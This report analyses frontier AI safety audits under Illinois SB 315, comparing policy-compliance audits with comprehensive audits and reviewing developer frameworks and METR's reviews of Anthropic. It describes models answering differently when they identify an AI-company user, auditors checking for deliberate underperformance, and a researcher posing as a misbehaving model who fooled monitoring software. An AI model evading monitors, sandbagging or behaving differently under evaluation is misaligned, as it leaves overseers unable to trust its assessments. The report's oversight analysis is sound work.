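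The policies of Elon Musk's company xAI show how a promise can become testable and still be weak. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), from February, the limit for a test of virology skills was "X%", with 15% as an example, so no auditor could have tested it. xAI had completed its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) by August, but introduced its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize". Under one precise threshold, a model was fit for release only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. An auditor could easily check this, but a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* also argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kinds of misaligned behaviour that could cause a catastrophe.

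xAI was also one of three companies to receive a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). A company with a failing grade for safety could still pass a policy-compliance audit every year, provided its policy asked little enough of it.

### Policies that change before the auditor arrives

Developers can rewrite their policies whenever they like. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to stop development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic ended its policy of pausing in February 2026.

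Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic argues that if one company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It now promises to delay in narrower circumstances, for instance when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether those circumstances apply. An auditor would find it much harder to show that Anthropic had broken this promise than the old one.

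Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, defended the rewrite, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the Midas Project, a campaign group. Karnofsky said the old policy had put enormous pressure on Anthropic to conclude that its models lacked dangerous abilities, because the opposite conclusion could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He didn't believe the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. If he is right about the pressure, strict promises can distort the measurements that trigger them, and an audit that takes those measurements as given wouldn't detect the distortion.

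Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining its changes at length, but found no clear justification for other changes. In 2025 xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind removed a figure for how much a model would have to speed up AI research before it counted as dangerous. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so an auditor would no longer know whose minutes to request. Revisions can also add detail. In April 2026 Google DeepMind updated its announcement of the policy (2025) to introduce lower capability levels, which should help it spot less extreme risks sooner. More changes are likely before the Illinois audits begin. Microsoft says it expects to revise its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) significantly over time.

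Developers sometimes rewrite their policies just before a law takes effect. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) is dated 31 December 2025, the day before California's law began to apply. According to Gallagher, Anthropic also prepared for that law by publishing a separate compliance document, which was much thinner than its scaling policy and attached no binding safeguards to the levels of risk it defined. Anthropic confirms in its current scaling policy that it handles such legal requirements in separate documents. If it does the same in Illinois, the audit will cover the compliance document but not most of the promises that made the scaling policy well known. The ban on false statements would offer some protection, since Anthropic couldn't claim to follow its scaling policy if it didn't.

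Illinois allows a developer to weaken its safety policy as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer could apparently relax a limit on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and explain the change four weeks later. The auditor would compare the release with the policy in force on Tuesday and find no deviation. An auditor could help most by listing the date of each policy change beside the dates of the releases it affected.

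### Checking the procedure but not the result

Anthropic already commissions an outside review about once a year, but limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* had the same limit, as does version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still listed as current on the policy's page on 2 December. A procedural reviewer can confirm that the company wrote a risk report and sent it to the board, but doesn't assess whether the report's reasoning is sound.

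Another part of the current policy addresses that question by requiring outside experts, in some cases, to review the risk reports themselves and publish their disagreements. A review is required if a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the company has redacted important information from the public report. Otherwise, it is required only if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, requests one. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment.

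If a developer's policy promised a result, an Illinois auditor would have to check whether the developer achieved it, as well as whether it followed procedure. Anthropic, for instance, says it will keep its protections against biological misuse at least as strong as its existing ones. If the policy under audit made a promise like that, the auditor would need evidence of the protections' strength, such as the results of similar attacks on the old and new versions, rather than just confirmation that staff had met to discuss them.

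Facebook's privacy assessments show what can happen when an assessor relies too heavily on the company. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered Facebook to have an outside firm assess its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC did the assessments, and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively in the two years to February 2017. But in December 2015, during that period, Facebook had learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica held data that an app developer had harvested from Facebook users. The public didn't learn the scale of the problem until 2018, when Facebook estimated that it affected up to 87 million people.

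PwC had assessed Facebook against the company's own description of its privacy programme. Its conclusion may have been accurate by that standard, but people could not rely on it as assurance that their data was safe. When the commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, it also ordered future assessors to gather and test their own evidence rather than rely primarily on what managers told them. Regulators could impose the same rule on AI auditors.

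### The broken promises an audit could expose

These weaknesses make policy-compliance audits a poor test of safety, but the audits still have some use. Several developers have been accused of breaking their own policies, and outsiders have had no way to determine whether they did.

A week after xAI published its honesty limit in August 2025, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, according to Gallagher. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI answered that its policy was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.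 Two outside commentators found the wording unambiguous. In each case, an auditor would have had to choose an interpretation of the policy and defend it in a signed report.

The third dispute is a factual one about which model Google's Deep Think mode ran on. Google promises new safety evaluations when an update materially improves a model's performance. On 12 February 2026 it released a version of Deep Think that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations still applied, and later added that it had carried out further ones. A week after the release it launched Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on this new model. Outsiders can't check, but an auditor with access to Google's deployment records could probably find out in a day.

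The findings of a yearly audit would often come months after a release, too late for anyone who had relied on the developer's promise to follow its policy. Expecting an audit might still make a developer more careful, or at least lead it to decide what its policy means before a release depends on it.

The same prospect could also encourage developers to promise less. In Illinois a developer risks a penalty for breaking a promise, and vague promises are hard to break. Gallagher similarly expects that Anthropic would pass an audit against its compliance document, because she thinks the company designed the document to be easy to pass. Auditors could counter this by listing the clauses they could not test and explaining why. If the list was long, the developer would still have technically complied with its policy, but customers and legislators could see how little it had promised.

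## Comprehensive audits of a developer's safety and security

A comprehensive audit assesses whether a developer's systems, security and decisions are adequate, regardless of its own policy. The fullest proposal for one is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors published in January 2026. Some of them work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, so they know the work well but also stand to gain from more of it. A comprehensive audit could catch problems that a policy-compliance audit would miss, but auditors would have to judge what is adequate, often without an agreed standard.

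### What the auditor examines

The proposal covers four kinds of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as using a model to plan a cyberattack or build a biological weapon
- unintended behaviour, from permanently deleting important files to escaping human control
- failures of information security, such as the theft of model weights or user data
- "emergent social phenomena", meaning harms that involve neither misuse nor malfunction, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot

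California's and New York's laws leave out emergent social phenomena. Illinois would rarely cover them either, because it counts only very large harms from a single incident. Brundage and colleagues compared their categories with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The categories covered every incident except those that did little harm and those that didn't involve frontier AI, such as accidents with self-driving cars. This suggests that the categories capture everyday harms well, but past incidents are a weak guide to unprecedented catastrophes.

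For each kind of risk, the auditor checks whether the developer's claims are true and then judges its practices against its own policy, the law and industry best practice. Experts would write further criteria where these give too little guidance.

The auditor examines the whole company because an accurate audit of one model can still be misleading about its developer. A developer runs many models, including research versions, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, so an audit of the best-known product could miss a more dangerous model. The product may also change a week after the audit, when engineers loosen a filter or connect a new tool. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm as part of software that chains many small steps together. Strong protection for the public service is little help if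 a thief can copy the model's weights from a poorly guarded research server. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls these mistakes "abstraction errors" because the auditor has treated one part as if it represented the whole.

A comprehensive audit covers the company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Records of how a company used its chips can reveal a large training run or a heavily used internal model that nobody had mentioned. Governance includes who can stop a release and whether staff feel able to object. Documents alone seldom show the latter. In an interview for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, said that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said.

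Buck, of Redwood Research, thinks the proposal merges two jobs that need different skills. One is producing new facts, for instance by trying to break into a company's network, and the other is working out how much risk the available facts imply. In a LessWrong post, he doubts that the same organisation should do both, and expects outsiders to produce only a small share of the facts that matter. The proposal partly allows for the difference in skills, since a lead auditor can hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit. But the lead auditor still has to know whether the company's own facts are reliable, and the best way to find out is often to reproduce some of them.

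### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who spent three weeks testing a model and one who spent three years inside the company might both conclude that its risks are low, but readers should have much more confidence in the second conclusion. Accountants mark this difference by stating whether a report gives "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level describes how far readers can rely on the conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could report with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are poor.

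| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | When the proposal expected it to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already feasible in January 2026 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with prompt investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with prompt investment |

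At AAL-1, the auditor concentrates on one system. The developer lets the auditor query several versions of the model, read its reasoning and switch off its safety filters. It also provides an organisation chart, some internal information about the system and written statements about how it trained the model, most of which the auditor takes on trust. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests and glaring gaps between the developer's policy and its paperwork, but not abilities that take unusual skill to bring out, systems the developer didn't mention, or deliberate concealment. The proposal concedes that some other fields wouldn't call this an audit.

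Tests at this level may also be unreliable because a model can respond differently depending on who appears to be testing it. In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied the user's identity. Krywko reports that the models tended to answer more cautiously when they identified the user as an employee of an AI company. The effects were small on average, but newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have identified the user, so an auditor would struggle to detect the change in behaviour.

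At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered first-hand. The developer hands over its full safety documents, samples of its training and testing logs, and records of how it allocated computing power. The auditor interviews staff in several departments, repeats some of the company's own tests, looks for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, and checks that the model under audit is the one customers use. An audit like this can expose careless work, cherry-picked results, and practices that differ from the written policy. The auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't lying, so a secret training run could go unnoticed.

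At AAL-3, auditors can examine any system or decision, including model weights and training data, and they stay for years. Software continuously monitors for changes in the models and for unexplained use of computing power. An oversight body receives the unredacted reports, and someone other than the developer pays for the audit. Auditors should then be able to detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. They still have to assume that nobody has tampered with the monitoring software and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent.

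AAL-4 resembles an arms control inspection. Several independent teams make unannounced visits, chips produce tamper-evident records of what they ran, and whistleblowers can earn rewards for reporting hidden computers. These measures are meant to catch a developer that spends heavily to deceive its auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need this much certainty to trust each other's promises about AI. Even then, auditors couldn't rule out a completely new method of cheating.

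The proposal recommends AAL-1 for every frontier developer and, as a near-term goal, AAL-2 for the most advanced. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since a $1 million audit would cost a developer just above Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold 0.2% of its yearly revenue. Getting access is harder, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 also depend on monitoring technology that doesn't yet work well enough.

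### Reaching a conclusion without an agreed threshold

Nobody has settled how much risk a developer may take, but an auditor can write its own criteria. It might decide that no single employee should be able to copy a model's weights. Accountants' rules allow auditors to use their own criteria if these pass the rules' tests of suitability. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors also fix the question, the measure and the criteria for success before they see any results. This stops them from adjusting the criteria to fit a conclusion that they or their clients prefer.

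An auditor can also examine the developer's own argument that the risk is low. If the evidence doesn't support the argument, the auditor can report that without having a view on where the limit should be. Much of METR's work for Anthropic has taken this form, beginning with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). That review examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of two of its models sabotaging the company's work or its customers', and METR agreed with the claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts a METR review of this kind among the first audits at AAL-1. Three of the paper's authors work at METR.

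METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, shows the method in more detail. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The model couldn't fully automate AI research, and Anthropic treated AI research as an early sign of what models could do in other fields. Its models had reached the top of the scale on most of its autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

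METR found several faults in Anthropic's employee survey. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "less than 50%", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have given the same answer. Five employees at first gave other answers. Anthropic followed up with them, and then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". METR dropped this point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the sentence.

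METR also found gaps in the reasoning. AI might speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it could do all of it, for example if models ran every experiment while people chose only the overall direction. And Anthropic hadn't explained why AI research would give early warning of danger in fields such as biological weapons.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence from elsewhere. It had tested the model itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. An auditor working before the release wouldn't have had the evidence from public use, and might have had to report that the case was unproven.

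For each major claim, METR graded how clearly Anthropic had presented the evidence and how well the reasoning supported the claim, then stated whether it agreed. It called an issue "critical" only if the issue made it significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion, and it found no critical issues. Readers could see from these separate findings that METR accepted the conclusion but thought the argument for it was poor, which a single pass or fail would not have shown.

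This method works best when the risk is far below any limit a reasonable person might choose. "Very low" could mean one chance in a thousand or one in a million, and METR could agree that the risk was very low without deciding which. If the risk had been much closer to the limit, METR's agreement would have depended on which meaning it chose.

Auditors can also compare a developer with its competitors. If most of them require two people to approve a copy of the model weights, a developer that doesn't needs a good reason. Such comparisons are becoming easier as more companies let outsiders assess them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally and the risk that those agents could start operating outside the company's control. METR (2026) also describes how one of its researchers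 spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitoring software with modest effort. But the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have revealed the plan if they had been monitored too, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

But competitors can all be weak in the same way. In Stelling and colleagues' comparison, even a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have earned only about half the available marks. Comparisons may also make companies less willing to cooperate. Buck notes that METR deliberately made its four-company report hard to use for ranking, and argues that developers have more to lose from sharing private information if assessors use it to compare them.

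### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's news summary *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a much deeper review, which METR carried out at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the company's own use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but didn't pay it.

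METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the increase, perhaps 80%. The work came close to AAL-2 in length and access, but it addressed one question about the company instead of all four kinds of risk.

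Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. But readers who doubt those conclusions have little except METR's reputation to judge them by.

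Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends this arrangement. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see the information and share their conclusions. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too strong, since auditors in other fields also read confidential records and publish only their conclusions. But those auditors usually apply criteria their readers already know, whereas METR's readers had neither agreed criteria nor most of the evidence.

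Auditors who work alongside a company's staff may also come to share its outlook. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that placing auditors among employees was a recipe for this kind of "cultural capture". METR disclosed that its evaluator had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the evaluator's work. California's proposed Assure Act would make it compulsory to place auditors among employees, so the problem would affect more companies.

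Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR reported that the check was dropped but reached no conclusion about the division. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors assume the worst when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors sometimes do. Otherwise a company with something to hide does better by refusing. But Buck points out that when the website AI Lab Watch gave Google a poor security rating because the company had disclosed little, some Google DeepMind employees found the ratings less credible. An auditor can largely avoid this problem by reporting "no access" separately from "inadequate", so that readers don't mistake a refusal for a problem the auditor found.

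METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the same access and covered the company's August report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

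Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the review. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes her as writing that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed. So even people at the same organisation expressed different degrees of confidence. More data might narrow the estimate, but it wouldn't settle what counts as dramatic.

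### One developer under both kinds of audit

Corvane, a hypothetical developer, promises in its safety policy to test the final version of a model for dangerous skill in biology, cyberattacks and acting without human control before releasing it to the public. It also promises to hold the model back if any score exceeds a published limit.

Corvane finished training a new model in February. From then on, 600 engineers used it to write software, including the code for training its successor, and they often left it running unattended overnight. Corvane never assessed the risks of this use. In August it ran all three tests on the final version. Every score was below the limit, and Corvane released the model.

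An auditor checking Corvane against its policy would compare the dates of the tests with the date of the release, confirm which version the company tested, and check the scores against the limits. The report might read:

> Corvane substantially complied with its safety policy. It completed all three tests on the final version of the model before release, and every score was below the published limit. We found no material deviations. The policy contains no commitments about internal use, and we did not examine internal use.

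All of this would be true. The last sentence matters most, but a hurried reader would probably remember only that Corvane had complied. Under the Illinois act, the auditor would also have to review Corvane's summaries to the state about internal use and decide whether it was good enough for Corvane to report that it had made no assessment.

A comprehensive auditor would probably discover the internal use from the records of computing power, which would show the model running heavily from February. Engineers could then explain what they had used it for. The auditor would need a criterion, and might have announced before starting that a developer should assess a model before using it extensively inside the company. The Illinois act offers some support for this, since it requires a developer's policy to cover the review of safeguards before extensive internal use. The four large developers that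 joined METR's pilot also treated internal use as a risk worth assessing. This auditor's report might read:

> Corvane's controls on public releases worked as its policy describes, but its controls on internal use were inadequate. From February to August, about 600 employees used the model, some of them to write training code, and Corvane did not assess whether the model could misuse that access. Corvane argues that the August tests prove the risk was low. We give this argument limited weight because the tests covered the released version, which had safeguards that the internal version lacked. We found no evidence of harm, but Corvane kept too few logs for us to rule it out. We recommend an assessment before any future model enters extensive internal use. Our assurance is moderate (AAL-2). We relied on samples of the company's records and assumed that it had not deliberately concealed anything.

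The assurance level would have affected whether the auditor found the problem. An auditor at AAL-1 would have concentrated on the released product, and could easily have missed six months of internal use unless someone mentioned it. At AAL-2, the auditor would probably have found it through records and interviews. If Corvane had falsified those records, the auditor might have needed AAL-3 to find it.

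### Where the missing standard matters most

Corvane could reasonably object to the word "inadequate", because its policy didn't require an assessment and the Illinois act sets no minimum for how developers manage internal use. A different auditor with the same evidence might have called the omission "an area for improvement", since the August scores were low and nobody had come to harm. Neither auditor would have made a mistake, and Corvane could hire the milder one the following year.

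Supporters of comprehensive audits accept much of this. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, states that companies need "a meaningful set of safety and security standards" to be audited against, and that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria exist yet. On this point, Brundage and colleagues agree with the trade groups that opposed the Illinois audit. Unlike those groups, they want auditors, companies and regulators to develop the criteria while audits are under way.

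The lack of a standard affects some parts of the Corvane report more than others. Two competent auditors would agree that 600 employees used the model for six months without an assessment, because the records prove it. They would probably also agree that tests of a version with safeguards reveal little about a version without them, since readers can follow that reasoning for themselves. They are likely to disagree only about how serious the failure was and whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

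More precise criteria would reduce the disagreement, but the auditor would have to invent them. A rule that a developer must assess any model before 100 employees use it would lead different auditors to the same result, but the choice of 100 over 50 or 500 would be hard to defend. If each auditing firm chose its own number, one firm's "adequate" would mean something different from another's, and readers couldn't compare developers. By the tests accountants apply to criteria, comprehensive audits are likely to do well on relevance and badly on reliability.

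Publishing the evidence can partly make up for this, because readers who see what the auditor saw can apply their own limit. But the evidence in a comprehensive audit is often what developers most want to keep private, such as details of their security or training methods. A policy-compliance auditor can publish the promise beside a short finding that the developer kept it. Without a standard, a comprehensive auditor has to explain much more, and may have to leave out the facts that would make the explanation convincing, as METR did in November.

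Comprehensive audits are still useful without a standard. In its reviews, METR found monitoring software that a researcher could fool and a misleading sentence in a risk report, and an audit against Anthropic's written promises might have missed both. Corvane's directors, customers and insurers would learn more from the comprehensive report than from the clean one, even if they disagreed with its wording. Penalties are harder to justify, because a state that fined Corvane after an auditor called its controls inadequate would be punishing the company for breaking a rule that the auditor had written.

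## The industry's objection, premise by premise

Trade groups argued that the Illinois audit would judge developers by rules nobody had agreed on, which was also Corvane's complaint. Much of their case applies better to a comprehensive audit than to the one Illinois will require. But they were right that auditors could treat similar developers differently, and this can happen even when an auditor only checks a developer against its own promises.

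### Who opposed the bill and who supported it

The most detailed objection came from NetChoice, a trade association that campaigns for free enterprise online. In its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), dated 26 May, NetChoice told a House committee that frontier safety audits had "no recognized auditing standards, certified auditors or established methodologies". It argued that developers would have to hire auditors who didn't exist or risk a penalty. A week later, in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the group's vice president, Bos (2026), asked Governor JB Pritzker to veto the bill or at least remove the audit requirement.

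The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) also asked for a veto, warning in *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) that audits could become "process for process's sake" and produce "inconsistent evaluations". The Consumer Technology Association (2026), which represents more than 1,200 companies, wrote that there were too few qualified auditors and "no consensus on the standards" they should follow. Schweikert's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (2026) reports that TechNet's representative, Ninia Linero, told senators the bill would force private firms into "highly subjective determinations". The Chamber of Progress opposed the bill on similar grounds.

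The American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, objected mainly to the cost. Its director, Jeremy Kudon, said that startups with few or no lawyers would have to spend scarce capital on compliance. But the audit applies only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Kudon expects more companies to pass that figure as AI grows. That seems likely, but a company of that size can afford lawyers.

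Not all frontier developers shared these objections. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill, though Anthropic was among those who asked for changes to it. OpenAI saw the bill as a step towards a single national standard, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Anthropic already commissions outside reviews of its compliance, so the audit would add less to its costs than to those of a competitor that doesn't. Their support is good evidence that developers can comply with the law, but weaker evidence that the audits will be useful, since a company may support an audit it expects to pass.

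The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, had complained on 13 May that nothing in the bill would stop a next-door neighbour from acting as the auditor. The sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, then added requirements on auditors' competence and independence, and Curran became a chief co-sponsor on 27 May. TechNet still objected after seeing the changes.

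### The five steps of the argument

Together, the trade groups' complaints suggest an argument with five steps:

1. No agreed safety standard for frontier AI exists.
2. Without one, auditors will judge similar developers differently.
3. Readers can't tell whether a long list of failings means that the developer was careless or that the auditor was strict.
4. Publishing the findings therefore damages reputations without informing anyone.
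5. States should wait for a standard before requiring audits.

NetChoice, CCIA and the Consumer Technology Association wrote to Illinois officials about compliance costs, penalties and uncertainty rather than reputations. The fourth step still fairly extends their case, because Illinois requires developers to publish the results. If auditors are inconsistent, some developers will look worse than they deserve.

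### Whether there is anything to audit against

NetChoice told the committee that the bill contained "no standards for what audits should assess". This is wrong about the Illinois audit, which assesses the developer against its own safety policy and the duties in Section 10. An auditor can check compliance with most of these requirements without deciding how safe a model should be.

NetChoice also objected that the act requires "generally accepted auditing standards" when none exist for frontier model safety. Edly-Allen's first version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of 11 May, required only that audits be "consistent with best practices". She added "generally accepted auditing standards" on 19 May, in a second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), and the phrase remains in the signed law, as the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase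 of AI regulation* (2026) confirms. NetChoice is right that nobody has written generally accepted auditing rules specifically for frontier AI. But the act doesn't require rules specific to AI, and accountants already apply general rules to almost any subject.

The first step of the argument is much stronger against comprehensive audits, as even their supporters accept. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights defends Illinois partly by arguing that the state sensibly asked for a check on compliance instead of a judgement on whether safeguards are good enough, because experts still dispute safety benchmarks.

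That defence works only if developers write specific policies. TechNet's complaint about subjective determinations is accurate when a developer's promise is vague and when an auditor assesses internal controls.

NetChoice's point about the supply of auditors is harder to answer. If every competent firm turned down the work, a developer would break the law through no fault of its own, because the act makes no exception for this. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the $3 million penalty that NetChoice warned of applies only to repeat violations. The attorney general might well choose not to pursue a developer that had tried every firm, but the legislature could have written an exception.

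NetChoice also predicted that developers would move to states with clearer rules. Moving their engineers probably wouldn't help, because the audit requirement doesn't depend on where a developer does its research. Under a separate provision, any large developer that makes a frontier model available in Illinois must also file a disclosure statement.

### Vague terms in the law

NetChoice also complained that auditors couldn't check compliance with terms the bill left undefined. It asked, for example, whether a 0.1% chance of catastrophe would count as "unreasonable" and how often a person would have to review an AI system's decisions for oversight to be "meaningful". It said an audit against such terms would be "theater".

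Two of the terms it attacked aren't in the part of the bill that regulates developers.

| Term NetChoice attacked | In the Illinois act? | What it means for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| "Unreasonable catastrophic risk" | No | Nothing to assess |
| "Severe emotional distress" to a child | No | Nothing to assess |
| No "meaningful human oversight" | Yes, in the definition of catastrophic risk | May affect which risks the policy has to cover |
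| "Generally accepted auditing standards" | Yes | The auditor must choose a rulebook and justify the choice |

The Senate had already passed its text when NetChoice testified, and the House didn't amend it. The missing terms appear in a different bill, Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. That bill would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk, and also covered chatbots' effects on children. NetChoice seems to have directed part of its testimony at the wrong bill. Bos left the passage out of the veto request a week later.

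The act's wording on human oversight could cause some difficulty. A cyberattack by an AI model counts towards catastrophic risk only if the model acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Suppose a developer's policy ignores attacks in which a person glances at the model's progress once a day. The auditor would have to decide whether a daily glance is meaningful oversight before deciding whether the policy omits something the act requires. Such questions should be uncommon, because the auditor will spend most of the time on the developer's promises rather than on the definition of a catastrophe. The developer could also settle the matter in advance by stating in its policy how it reads the phrase.

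Vague drafting is a separate problem from the lack of a safety standard. Legislators could define "meaningful" without any agreement on how safe a model should be, and a detailed standard for securing model weights would not make the word any clearer.

Didech's bill would have helped address the objection that audits are theatre by requiring the auditor to report every part of a developer's policy that was too unclear to check. The act that the Illinois General Assembly passed does not require this, although an auditor may still report those parts.

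### Two equally careful developers

Pellam and Ostrey are invented developers with identical safety records. Each promises in its safety policy to investigate every security alert about its model weights within a day. Each received 2,000 alerts in 2028 and investigated 40 of them late. A third invented developer, Lanning, made the same promise and received the same number of alerts, but investigated 120 of them late.

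Since the Illinois act doesn't define a material deviation, each auditor has to choose a cut-off. Pellam's auditor counts an investigation as materially late if it missed the deadline by a day or more, while the auditors of Ostrey and Lanning count only those that missed it by more than a week.

| How late the investigation was | Pellam | Ostrey | Lanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 24 | 24 | 72 |
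| 1 to 3 days | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| More than 3 days, up to 7 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| More than 7 days | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **All late investigations** | **40** | **40** | **120** |
| Auditor's cut-off | 1 day or more | More than 7 days | More than 7 days |
| **Material deviations published** | **16** | **1** | **3** |

Pellam appears sixteen times worse than Ostrey, although their records are the same. It also appears five times worse than Lanning, which was late three times as often as Pellam. None of the auditors made a mistake or favoured a client, so the trade groups are right that honest auditors could reach inconsistent results.

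A reader who sees only the number 16 can't tell how many investigations were late. Sixteen deviations would mean 40 late investigations if the auditor counted delays of a day or more, but 640 if the auditor counted only delays of more than a week and the mix of long and short delays was the same. The reader couldn't tell a fairly careful developer from one that neglected almost a third of its alerts.

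However, a safety standard wouldn't have prevented this disagreement. Even if the law required every developer to investigate alerts within a day, the auditors could still have disagreed about how late was too late. They lacked a shared rule on materiality, which belongs in an auditing standard. Such a rule should be much easier to agree on than a safety standard, because writing it doesn't require deciding how large a risk of catastrophe is acceptable.

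Edly-Allen's first version would have avoided the problem in this case. It required auditors to report "any identified instances of noncompliance", so they would have reported counts of 40, 40 and 120. The later version replaced this with "material deviations". That spares readers a long list of investigations that were a few hours late, but it gives auditors the discretion that makes their counts hard to compare.

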